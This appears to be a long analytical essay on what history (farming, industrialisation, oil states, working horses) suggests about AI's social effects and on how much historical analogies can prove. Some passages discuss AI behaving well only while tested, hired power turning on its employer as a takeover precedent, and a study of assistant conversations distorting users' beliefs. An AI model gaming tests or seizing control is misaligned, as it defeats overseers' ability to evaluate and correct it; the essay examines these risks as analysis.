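People came to depend on farming because there were too many of them for foraging to feed and because they had lost the skills to forage. Something similar happened in industrial Britain, whose population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 20.8 million in 1851. Even if all the hand spinners had kept their spinning wheels, they could not have clothed everyone as cheaply as the mills did.

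AI could create the first kind of dependency without any population growth. Suppose a hospital uses AI to examine five times as many scans as its radiologists could. Even if the radiologists keep their skills, the hospital can't go back to relying on them alone without turning most patients away. They also couldn't check every result by hand.

There is already some evidence of the second kind. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Something else that changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients, may explain the drop. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?*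 (2026) argues that overreliance on chatbots has the same effect on their users.

Even if experienced doctors kept all their skills, the profession could lose those skills as they retired. Suppose careers last 40 years, equal numbers retire each year, and from now on newcomers learn to work only with AI. After 10 years, three-quarters of the profession can still work without it. After 20 years half can, and after 40 years nobody can, so nobody left in the profession can teach the old skills.

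Losing a skill is sometimes harmless. Few people today can spin thread, and most would not want to, but shoppers can still tell a good shirt from a bad one. The loss matters more when people need the skill to judge whether the machine is doing well. A doctor who cannot read a scan, for example, cannot tell whether the AI has missed a tumour. Hospitals could protect themselves by having doctors do some examinations without AI. This would take time every week, however, and a hospital under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to stop.

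### If AI is a normal technology

People disagree about what to expect if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) argues that the two largest technological changes in history, farming and the factory, harmed most of the people they immediately affected, even though later generations gained enormously. It gives writing, iron and electronic communications as less certain examples. The essay accepts that vaccines, sanitation and washing machines did good almost from the start, but suggests that they differ from technologies that change production or coordination, which tend to help powerful people first.

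Farming began with more food, and industry with jobs and cheap goods, so the early benefits of AI offer little reassurance. The essay gives two-to-one odds that, if AI leads to a good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it did more harm than good for some period along the way.

The essay's author thought of farming and industry first, then asked ChatGPT for the five largest transformations and, in a question the author admits was leading, for the case against each. The list is therefore a poor basis for a general rule. One reader objected that electricity and the telephone were useful almost immediately and did far less harm.

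Two of the essay's claims also go too far. The first is that farming worsened health for about ten thousand years. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found a gradual recovery over 6,000 years. In some regions people had even grown larger by 2,000 years ago, apparently because they drank milk (*Milk consumption increased ancient human body size finds study*, Western University, 2023). The second claim is that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. Official returns for 1839 counted only about 420,000 people in textile mills, the main kind of factory, when Great Britain had more than 18 million people. Many more worked in industry, but in workshops, mines and their own homes.

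The phrase "normal technology" comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They too expect serious harm of the kind that followed the Industrial Revolution, such as inequality and worse working conditions. But they think AI is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and they expect it to change society over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They give the example of electricity, whose benefits hardly appeared in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories had to change their layout and reorganise work before electric power helped them much.

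They conclude that governments should build resilience, the ability of a society to absorb harm and keep working. This includes protecting the free press, requiring companies to report accidents, and spreading AI among many users so that no single party controls it. They forecast slow adoption but do not want governments to cause it. They think governments will have to act to secure the benefits of AI.

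Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now stress that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure how close it is to automating AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They grant that slowing AI can gain time, but object to defending existing institutions for their own sake. For example, if AI finds new drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they would look for ways to speed up the trials.

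A critic replies in *AI is not normal technology* that gradual effects would not make AI continuous with past technologies, since those effects could start gradually and then become abrupt. This is a fair objection to the label "normal technology", but a weaker one to the policy, which the critic thinks may be right for other reasons.

British history gives some support to both sides. Institutions did adapt. Parliament appointed factory inspectors in 1833, London began building its great sewers in 1859, and a strong Public Health Act followed in 1875. But the first large cotton mills had opened in the 1770s, so the response took between sixty and a hundred years. Resilience is a good aim, but in Britain most of it arrived after the worst of the damage. The 2026 essay expects any bad period with AI to be much shorter, but that would help only if the repairs came faster too, and faster technology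 does not by itself speed up lawmaking or construction.

### Later gains, and who received them

Wheat and steam engines had no goals, so any opposition came from people. Farmers took land from foragers, and in 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime to break the stocking frames that employers relied on. But the machines did nothing to stop people who wanted shorter hours or cleaner water. This supports the view of Clarke's critic that dependency keeps a technology in use but does not stop people from fixing its faults.

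Both changes also eventually brought large gains, and few people today would choose to undo them. That makes farming a weak precedent for permanent catastrophe.

Who received the gains also matters. In Britain, the gains from industrialization went largely to the children and grandchildren of the workers who had suffered. But many of the foragers who lost their land to farming left few descendants to benefit from it, so people today are poor judges of whether the change was good for those foragers. If AI systems displaced people as farmers displaced foragers, later prosperity would not compensate the people who were displaced.

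Workers were not guaranteed even the share they received. Landlords needed people to bring in the harvest and factory owners needed people to run the machines, so employers had to take notice when workers organised or refused to work. Wages caught up with output after 1840, when the economy still needed workers' labour. AI might remove that need.

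## Losing the power to bargain: oil states and working horses

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply the point about factory workers' bargaining power to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures work tolerably well for people because they depend on human labour and thinking. If AI took over most of that work, people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

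### Why institutions need people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep it going. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work, so they run into trouble if they treat people badly enough.
3. As AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
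4. Some things that harm people already pay well, and AI may be better than people at doing them.
5. A loss in one area leads to losses in others. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend more on lobbying against limits on AI.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and may struggle even to stay alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, because the need for people is easy to overlook while it lasts. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed fairly steady for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Businesses mostly pay people to make things for other people, who can afford them because they have jobs too.

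States need people to pay taxes, staff the government and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need did much to make governments more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and let more people vote. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else seizes power.

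In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer and ordinary economic figures look excellent, but people make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about an obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. A government could then cut the payments without losing revenue.

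### What a ruler gains from a school

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) define the curse as powerful organisations losing any reason to invest in people once general-purpose AI can do people's work. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries with a lot of oil or minerals to stay poor and badly governed. Political scientists call a state that gets most of its income from such resources, rather than from taxing its citizens, a rentier state.

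A small example shows the incentive. Suppose that a ruler can spend 10 on schooling, which raises citizens' output by 40. A 30% tax on the extra output brings in 12, so the ruler makes a profit of 2. Now suppose that AI does more and more of the work, so schooling adds less and less:

| Output added by schooling | Tax at 30% | Ruler's gain after spending 10 | Gain to ruler and citizens together |
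|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | +2 | +30 |
| 30 | 9 | −1 | +20 |
| 20 | 6 | −4 | +10 |
| 10 | 3 | −7 | 0 |

A ruler who cares only about revenue can lose the incentive to fund schools long before people's work becomes worthless. Schooling pays for itself out of taxes only if it adds at least 33⅓, so the ruler closes the schools in the second row, even though they still produce three times what they cost. By the last row, the tax returns only 3.

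Real rulers want things besides revenue. If closing the schools would lose the ruler an election or start a revolt, and avoiding that is worth at least 7 to the ruler, the schools stay open even in the last row. The argument about AI is largely about whether anything can make up the shortfall of 7.

Greater wealth might lead rulers to treat citizens well. Drago and Laine list it, along with moral change and incentives, as one of three reasons why states came to treat people better over the past few centuries, and they accept that AI would add to it. A ruler with an income of 10,000 could keep the schools open by spending 0.1% of it, and might do so out of decency, but citizens would then depend on the ruler's goodwill.

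Votes can also protect people. Many governments spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, because pensioners vote and because workers have parents and expect to grow old. Pensions are therefore a counterexample to the claim that states look after only the people they can tax. They are less reassuring about a world without workers, since the states that pay them still need the labor of the pensioners' children.

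Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, but sufficiently capable AI and robots could do those jobs too.

### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

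Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of the theory, because their governments can collect a large income with the help of very few citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and tested whether states that relied more on fuel exports scored lower five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the state's earlier score.

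The effect was substantial. Ross estimated that oil lowered the score of a state as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports equalled about 45% of GDP, by 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross's model implies that a new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

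Ross's most relevant finding for AI is that countries that exported a lot of food or other crops showed no such loss of democracy. Crops take many workers to grow, and most of the money goes to private sellers, whereas oil takes few workers and the state collects much of the income. This is roughly what one would expect if people's bargaining power comes from being needed.

But Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he used a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares each country only with itself over time. The method removes the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as their colonial history. Some of those differences might make a country both autocratic and reliant on oil, which would make oil appear to cause autocracy even if it didn't.

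Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed this problem by using fixed effects and data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic. They also examined 53 states that relied on natural resources individually, and judged that resources had helped or made no difference in 45 and might have done harm in only eight.

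In reply, Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They pointed out that the two-century record contains surprisingly little information about oil. No country produced at least $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and the money began to reach rulers directly.

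The pattern changed at about the same time. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 worth per person count as oil producers. Oil's effect after 1980 also appeared in models with fixed effects. Andersen and Ross agreed that most of the 53 states had become more democratic, but so had the rest of the world, and countries without oil had moved further.

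Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but his reply is persuasive because oil seems to have started to matter when rulers started to get the money, as a theory about incentives would predict.

Oil may not hinder democracy everywhere. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, conclude that this harm is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Indonesia and oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and oil may even have helped some new democracies last. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of the several measures of democracy they tried.

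The evidence best supports the modest claim that since the 1970s, oil has helped some autocrats stay in power. Ross's later review of the research, summarised in Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, also finds that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. There is much less evidence that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. If AI income works the same way, it would be more dangerous to people who have no vote when it arrives than to people who already have one.

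### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Drago and Laine report that oil provides about 30% of the state's revenue, and that its national fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for every inhabitant. Norway remains one of the world's most democratic countries.

The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised Norway's finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government. Consistent with this, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

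This is encouraging for rich democracies, which would enter an age of AI with institutions more like Norway's than Nigeria's. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians teach the children, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Norway's history therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large income that takes few workers to produce, but not whether a democracy would last if hardly any work needed people.

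Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better test of what happens without democracy. From 1995 to 2014, both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths in childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while a small circle around the president kept the oil money.

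Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers share oil money widely when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had come to power in the middle of a rebellion, so in terms of the example, the missing 7 came from fear of revolt.

Drago and Laine do not think a ruler's fear would protect people from the intelligence curse. A frightened ruler still has no economic reason to look after people, and can return to repression once the danger passes. They also expect AI to detect nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. This last point is a forecast, but if it is right, future autocrats would have more in common with Equatorial Guinea's president than with the sultan.

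### What happened to the horses

Oil states still need some of their people. For a case in which the need for a whole class of workers nearly vanished, writers on automation turn to horses. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that new technology could do to human workers what the tractor had done to them. The US Department of Agriculture's counts show how fast it happened:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
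|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.2 million | 1,000 |
| 1915 | 26.5 million | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 25.7 million | 246,000 |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 920,000 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 4.7 million |

The number of horses and mules fell by 88% in 45 years. Farmers had nothing against the animals, but they bred fewer foals, sold old horses for slaughter and bought tractors. Feeding horses and mules had taken more than a fifth of the country's cropland, which farmers with tractors could use to grow crops to sell.

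The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that working horses could always have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. People also need food and shelter, whatever their work is worth. The common reply that there will always be something for people to do is correct, but it only answers the concern if the work pays enough to live on.

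The history of working horses also shows the risk of judging too early. In England the number of working horses peaked in 1901, at about 3.25 million, some seventy years after the first railways between cities. Trains replaced horses on long journeys, but they also brought far more goods to the stations, and horses had to carry those goods the rest of the way. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over part of the work, then collapse before it has taken over everything. If that model is right, several good decades for wages would be weak evidence about the next one.

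Unlike horses, people own property. The tractor benefited the horse's owner but not the horse, and anyone with a large enough stake in AI companies could live well without a job. Because somebody will own these companies, it is hard to see how everyone could lose power at once. More likely, at least at first, a few owners will hold most of the power. Kulveit and colleagues think that even owners may gradually hand their decisions to AI systems they cannot understand, because those who insist on deciding for themselves will lose money.

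Ownership also depends on a government that respects it, as Māori found when settlers controlled the government and the army. Voting, which horses never had, is a stronger protection because a person's vote counts the same whether or not they have a job. Its value would shrink if ministers relied on AI to draft laws and explain what they meant.

Unlike horses, people can also organise and strike. But strikes would lose their force once employers stopped needing the labour, and people would have to find other ways to pressure them.

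Horse numbers have partly recovered. The American Horse Council, an industry body, estimates that the US has between six and seven million today, mostly for sport and leisure. Many probably live better than a farm horse did in 1915, because people enjoy having them around. If people lost their bargaining power to AI systems, about the best they could hope for is that those systems would happen to like them and treat them well for that reason.

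### Jobs in 2026

Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that large firms would begin by hiring fewer junior staff, since this saves money without having to dismiss anyone. Some evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find that AI was putting people out of work on a large scale.

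The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it saw no clear fall in total employment. In November, Axios described a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from people firms never hired, and the report names AI only as a possible cause. According to Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs that have little to do with AI.

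These findings suggest that AI has made it harder for some young people to start a career, though other causes may explain part of the change. They provide almost no evidence about political power. A graduate who cannot find a first job can still vote and protest, and may be more inclined to do both. The governments of these countries also still rely on taxes from workers.

Government revenue would be a more direct sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse will be taking hold when ordinary countries start to depend on AI companies for revenue as oil states depend on oil. Kulveit and colleagues also want someone to track the share of major company decisions made by AI, since a company could keep its staff long after they had stopped influencing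 its decisions.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about a more personal kind of disempowerment. The researchers used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In one pattern, people asked for the exact words of messages to a romantic partner, sent them with few changes, and came back for the next one.

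Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common type, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average, which is a bad sign if companies train their systems on ratings. But the researchers measured only what might happen to individuals within a conversation, such as someone letting Claude write their love letters, which does not reduce that person's influence over the government.

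### Whether people would stand for it

All of this may make people sound rather passive, which is Jedlička's complaint about gradual scenarios in general. Every feedback loop in these scenarios makes things worse, as when rich AI companies buy influence and grow richer. Jedlička would add loops in which harm makes people angry and their anger slows the harm.

He gives several examples. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Marx's account of industrial society gave workers' movements a programme and helped bring about the conflict it described. Printing spread the ideas of the Reformation and so contributed to long religious wars. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI.

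People may even act before the technology arrives. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI. If enough people became convinced that such AI was close, they might force governments to redirect or stop its development. Predicting gradual disempowerment could then help to prevent it. He also expects countries to diverge, with Europe, for example, better placed to protect workers, so the loss of influence need not be uniform or worldwide.

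The examples are mixed evidence that resistance works. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. The Swing Riots may have achieved more. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places near the riots became more likely to elect reformers in 1831, a year before Parliament widened the vote, but the farm workers did not get the vote for another half-century.

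The best reply to Jedlička is that people will resist, but AI could remove the conditions that have let resistance succeed. In the past, strikers could stop production, and rebels could hope that soldiers would refuse to shoot. In Petrograd in 1917, troops ordered to fire on the crowds mutinied, and the tsar fell within days. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could take over both factory work and soldiering. An automated factory keeps running during a strike, and a drone has no family in the crowd to keep it from firing. Every successful revolt so far has been against a government that needed human soldiers, so past revolts are a poor guide to what would happen under a government that did not.

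Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that an automated security force would hold back a revolution. The criticism has some merit, since no government has such a force yet and people can see it coming. It is most convincing for the years before the force exists, when citizens can still strike and still have relatives in the army. They could use that time to demand protections that would last after their labour is no longer needed, such as a share in the ownership of AI companies or a law that keeps the police and the army under human command.

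He also accepts that they might fail. A government may crush a movement and come out stronger, and past societies' success in adapting to new technology is no guarantee, because we are looking only at the societies that survived. People also bargain hardest when they are already suffering, but here they would have to bargain before most of the predicted harm had happened. Similarly, American farms had more horses and mules in 1915 than ever before, even though 25,000 tractors were already at work.

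## How much a historical comparison can prove

Writers who worry about AI tend to cite what happened to the mammoth, the Māori and the working horse, and rarely mention newcomers and inventions that did little harm. Matthew Barnett, who asked why an AI should resemble a chimpanzee rather than a dog, made a general objection to choosing examples this way in 2024.

### Pictures and evidence

Barnett collected ten things that people had compared AI to, including octopuses, an alien species, the sorcerer's apprentice and the Coca-Cola company. He argued that these comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave, but make audiences feel they have seen a working model of one.

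In Barnett's view, an analogy can explain an unfamiliar idea or give someone a mental image, but neither use makes it an argument. An analogy can also serve as one example in a reference class, the set of past cases that people count as similar to a new one. The share of those cases that ended badly is the base rate. Barnett accepted this use of analogy as evidence, but considered it weak until somebody had searched for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones.

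Barnett gave human evolution as another example of an analogy chosen selectively. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception. Some researchers conclude that training could likewise leave an AI with goals its makers never intended. Barnett asked why they did not compare training with what a person learns in one lifetime. He also cited Quintin Pope, who points out that ancient and modern humans are different people who grew up separately and learned different things. Comparing them therefore does not show what happens when one trained system meets new surroundings, though it does show that a process can select for one thing and still produce creatures with other goals.

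One reader replied that Barnett had nothing better to offer, because nobody has a theory of how future AI systems will think. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, supports this. It reports that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and that experts disagree even about which chains of events to consider.

Barnett had described his expectations, including more regulation as AI's effects grew, as a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. The same reader replied that extrapolating also means choosing a comparison, because someone has to decide which trend to extend and what shape it has. For example, the number of horses and mules on American farms rose by 2.3 million between 1910 and 1915. Extending that trend in a straight line gives about 47 million in 1960, but there were 3.1 million. The number of tractors would have been a better guide,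 but choosing it required a view about what tractors could do.

Barnett's list also leaves out a use that scientists value, which is that a comparison can suggest what to check. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* quotes the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley, who exaggerated when he credited analogy with every discovery not made by accident. Researchers can borrow an idea from Patterson's work on lead and measure people's skills before AI changes them, even if they don't know how many other products turned out like leaded petrol.

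### A catalogue of things that went wrong

In January 2026 the economist James Miller published a catalogue of precedents for thirteen ways superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cause catastrophe. Written with a lot of help from AI, it has about a hundred entries, from the Praetorian Guard to melamine in Chinese milk. For each danger Miller looked for cases in which a similar pattern had already done serious harm, so the entries cannot show how often such patterns end in harm.

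Miller's stated aim was more modest, to show that fears about superintelligence extend patterns people have already seen. One real case is enough to show that something can happen. But a reader who reads about a hundred disasters will probably conclude that disaster is likely, and Miller encourages that conclusion by writing that history has shown the weaker party's position to be "fatally exposed".

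Ten of the catalogue's entries are about hired power that turned on its employer. The Praetorian Guard auctioned the Roman throne, the Mamluks took over Egypt, and in 2023 the Wagner Group sent armed columns towards Moscow. To estimate the odds of betrayal, a ruler would also need to know about the soldiers who stayed loyal. The catalogue includes Wagner's march, which ended within about a day, but omits the Swiss Guard, which has protected popes since 1506, and the Gurkhas, who have served Britain since 1815.

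The same section includes the Polish soldiers whom Napoleon sent to Haiti in 1802. Some of them deserted or changed sides rather than help restore slavery. Napoleon lost control of these soldiers, and most people today would be glad of it, so losing control does not always cause harm.

The catalogue's coverage of conquest has the same gap. It includes Cortés and Pizarro but not Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida in 1528 and led about 300 men inland. Four of them reached Mexico alive eight years later.

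Miller also lists systems that people depend on too much to replace, such as the software that routes internet traffic. Miller does not mention Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on one morning in 1967. Miller includes leaded petrol without mentioning that governments ended its use, and omits the ozone layer, which governments acted in time to protect from much worse damage.

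The entries also overlap. Factory farming and cancer each appear twice, and Pizarro followed Cortés's example, so the two conquests are hardly independent. A hundred such entries contain much less information than a hundred separate cases would.

According to Miller, the losers in these cases let a more capable force inside their defences, gave it control of something vital, and trusted rules or shared interests to restrain it. This is a reasonable hypothesis. To test it, someone would have to find the occasions when people took that risk and nothing went wrong.

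*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is more careful with individual cases. It matches each type of catastrophic risk with a precedent and discusses the differences as well as the similarities. But one precedent per risk is not enough to estimate a base rate either.

### Three chosen cases or twenty sampled ones

If *s* out of *n* past cases were harmful, a rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next one will be harmful at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The choice of cases can therefore change the estimate a great deal.

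The rule starts by treating every rate of harm from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then gives more weight to the rates that fit the cases better. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of three harmful cases in a row is *p*³, so each rate gets the weight *p*³. The weighted average of *p* is the area under the curve *p*⁴ between 0 and 1 (⅕) divided by the area under *p*³ (¼), which gives ⅘, or 80%. This is the same as adding one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to the real ones.

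| Cases | Harmful cases | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 80% |
| 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 100 | 100 | 99% |

The 80% estimate is fair only if whoever picked the three cases ignored how they ended. Someone who looks for harmful cases will find three, or a hundred, whether the true rate of harm is 5% or 95%. Finding them is then no evidence for either rate, and the estimate should stay at 50%, which is only the rule's starting assumption.

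Now suppose that a researcher lists every major new technology of the past three centuries, picks twenty at random, and finds that five caused severe and lasting harm. This time the estimate, 27%, gives some evidence of the true rate, but with only twenty cases that rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

Choosing cases at random does not help if the list they come from is biased. If 25 of 100 cases were harmful, and historians wrote about all 25 but only 19 of the 75 in which little happened, then 57% of the cases in the history books would be harmful. Selection can also hide danger. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so the absence of such disasters from the record is less reassuring than it seems.

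The researcher also has to decide which cases belong on the list. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that supporters of the "normal technology" view put AI in a class with electricity, the car and the internet. The second species argument puts it in a class with the arrival of more capable species, which went badly for large animals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that writers who treat future AI as a kind of alchemy are more likely to confuse people than to guide them. Its title suggests a third class, which might include markets and bureaucracies.

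Some reference classes are too small to be of much use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes the problem of drawing lessons from the invention of nuclear weapons, which happened only once. The right class depends on which of them contains the mechanism in question, and Laplace's rule cannot be used to determine that. It takes the kind of detailed argument that Barnett wanted people to make.

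### Five differences that affect every comparison

AI differs in several ways from every historical case it might be compared with. Two of the differences are that it works fast and can be copied. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. This dispute over credit does not change how quickly so many agents could work on one problem.

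The ability to copy AI agents mostly makes the dangers seen in historical cases worse. The East India Company took decades to build its army, whereas a company with enough computers can start thousands of trained agents at once. Copies also share their faults, so if one agent makes a mistake under certain conditions, the others are likely to make it too. Shared faults are easier to repair, though, since a developer who finds one can correct it in every copy it controls.

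**Speed** reduces the time people have to respond. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. This makes cases like Victorian Britain, where reform took decades but eventually came, less reassuring. However, people can prepare for fast failures. After automated trading contributed to a sudden market crash in 2010, American regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for shares whose prices moved too sharply. Such pauses work when people know beforehand which number to watch, which is harder with slow harm.

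**Deliberate design**, by contrast, is a reason to expect less harm from AI than the historical comparison suggests. Nobody designed the British settlers to be good for Māori, whereas AI developers can at least try to build systems that are good for people. But developers work largely by rewarding behaviour they can see, which can produce other traits too. Miller gives the example of silver foxes, whose ears, coats and skulls changed over generations as breeders selected the tamest animals. Developers also want systems that sell, which may make their designs less safe.

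An AI trained on human writing shares many human concepts, so it is probably less like an octopus or an alien than some of Barnett's examples suggest. This strengthens comparisons with human agents, not all of which are reassuring. Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow, and an AI trained on history books can learn from both men, although the people who oversee it can read the same books.

The most hopeful difference from the historical cases may be that developers can inspect an AI. Māori could not examine the Crown's intentions before signing the Treaty of Waitangi, or test how the settlers would behave over the next twenty years. Developers can put an AI through thousands of trial situations and study its internal workings. Testing has limits, however. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and made the car run cleanly until it was over. Researchers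 exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Similarly, an AI that can recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so inspectors need methods it does not expect.

The reassuring differences depend much more on what people choose to do than the worrying ones, so the two do not simply cancel out. Speed and copying come with the technology, but careful design and inspection happen only if somebody pays for them and is willing to delay a product when the results are bad.

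### When every comfort fails because "AI is different"

People who worry about AI often use such differences to dismiss reassuring precedents. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, objects to this and gives three examples:

- People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI. The usual answer is that slaves had human goals and limited power.
- Humans and chimpanzees do not pursue one goal relentlessly, so there is little reason to expect it of AI. The answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so that nobody can foresee.
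- AI companies have not dismissed their programmers to buy more computers, so AI is not yet improving itself in a runaway process. The answer is that a more capable system would get round whatever is holding it back.

Whenever someone offers a historical precedent, someone else dismisses it by imagining a system so capable that no comparison could apply. AgentMa calls this premise "self-sealing" because no observation of present AI can count against a claim about superintelligence. According to the essay, the premise is why some well-informed people put the risk at 1% and others at 50%.

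This is a good criticism of anyone who says "AI is different" and stops there. But the reassuring examples were chosen as selectively as Miller's alarming ones. Coerced populations also include the Mamluks, who were slave soldiers, and the enslaved people of Haiti, who defeated Napoleon's army and founded their own state in 1804.

Observations also change people's minds more than the essay allows. AgentMa quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel at length on how easily clever people can argue about the wrong questions. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its progress in mathematics. If that progress had stalled, the same reasoning would presumably have led Patel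 to a later forecast.

AgentMa also argues that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented technology should be even less reliable. A commenter posting as an AI agent called Luci, under the Substack version of *But AI is Different*, correctly points out that the same doubt applies to the claim that AI resembles past cases. The commenter concludes that people should be very uncertain, and therefore cautious because the stakes are so high. How much caution is justified depends on its downsides, which the commenter does not discuss.

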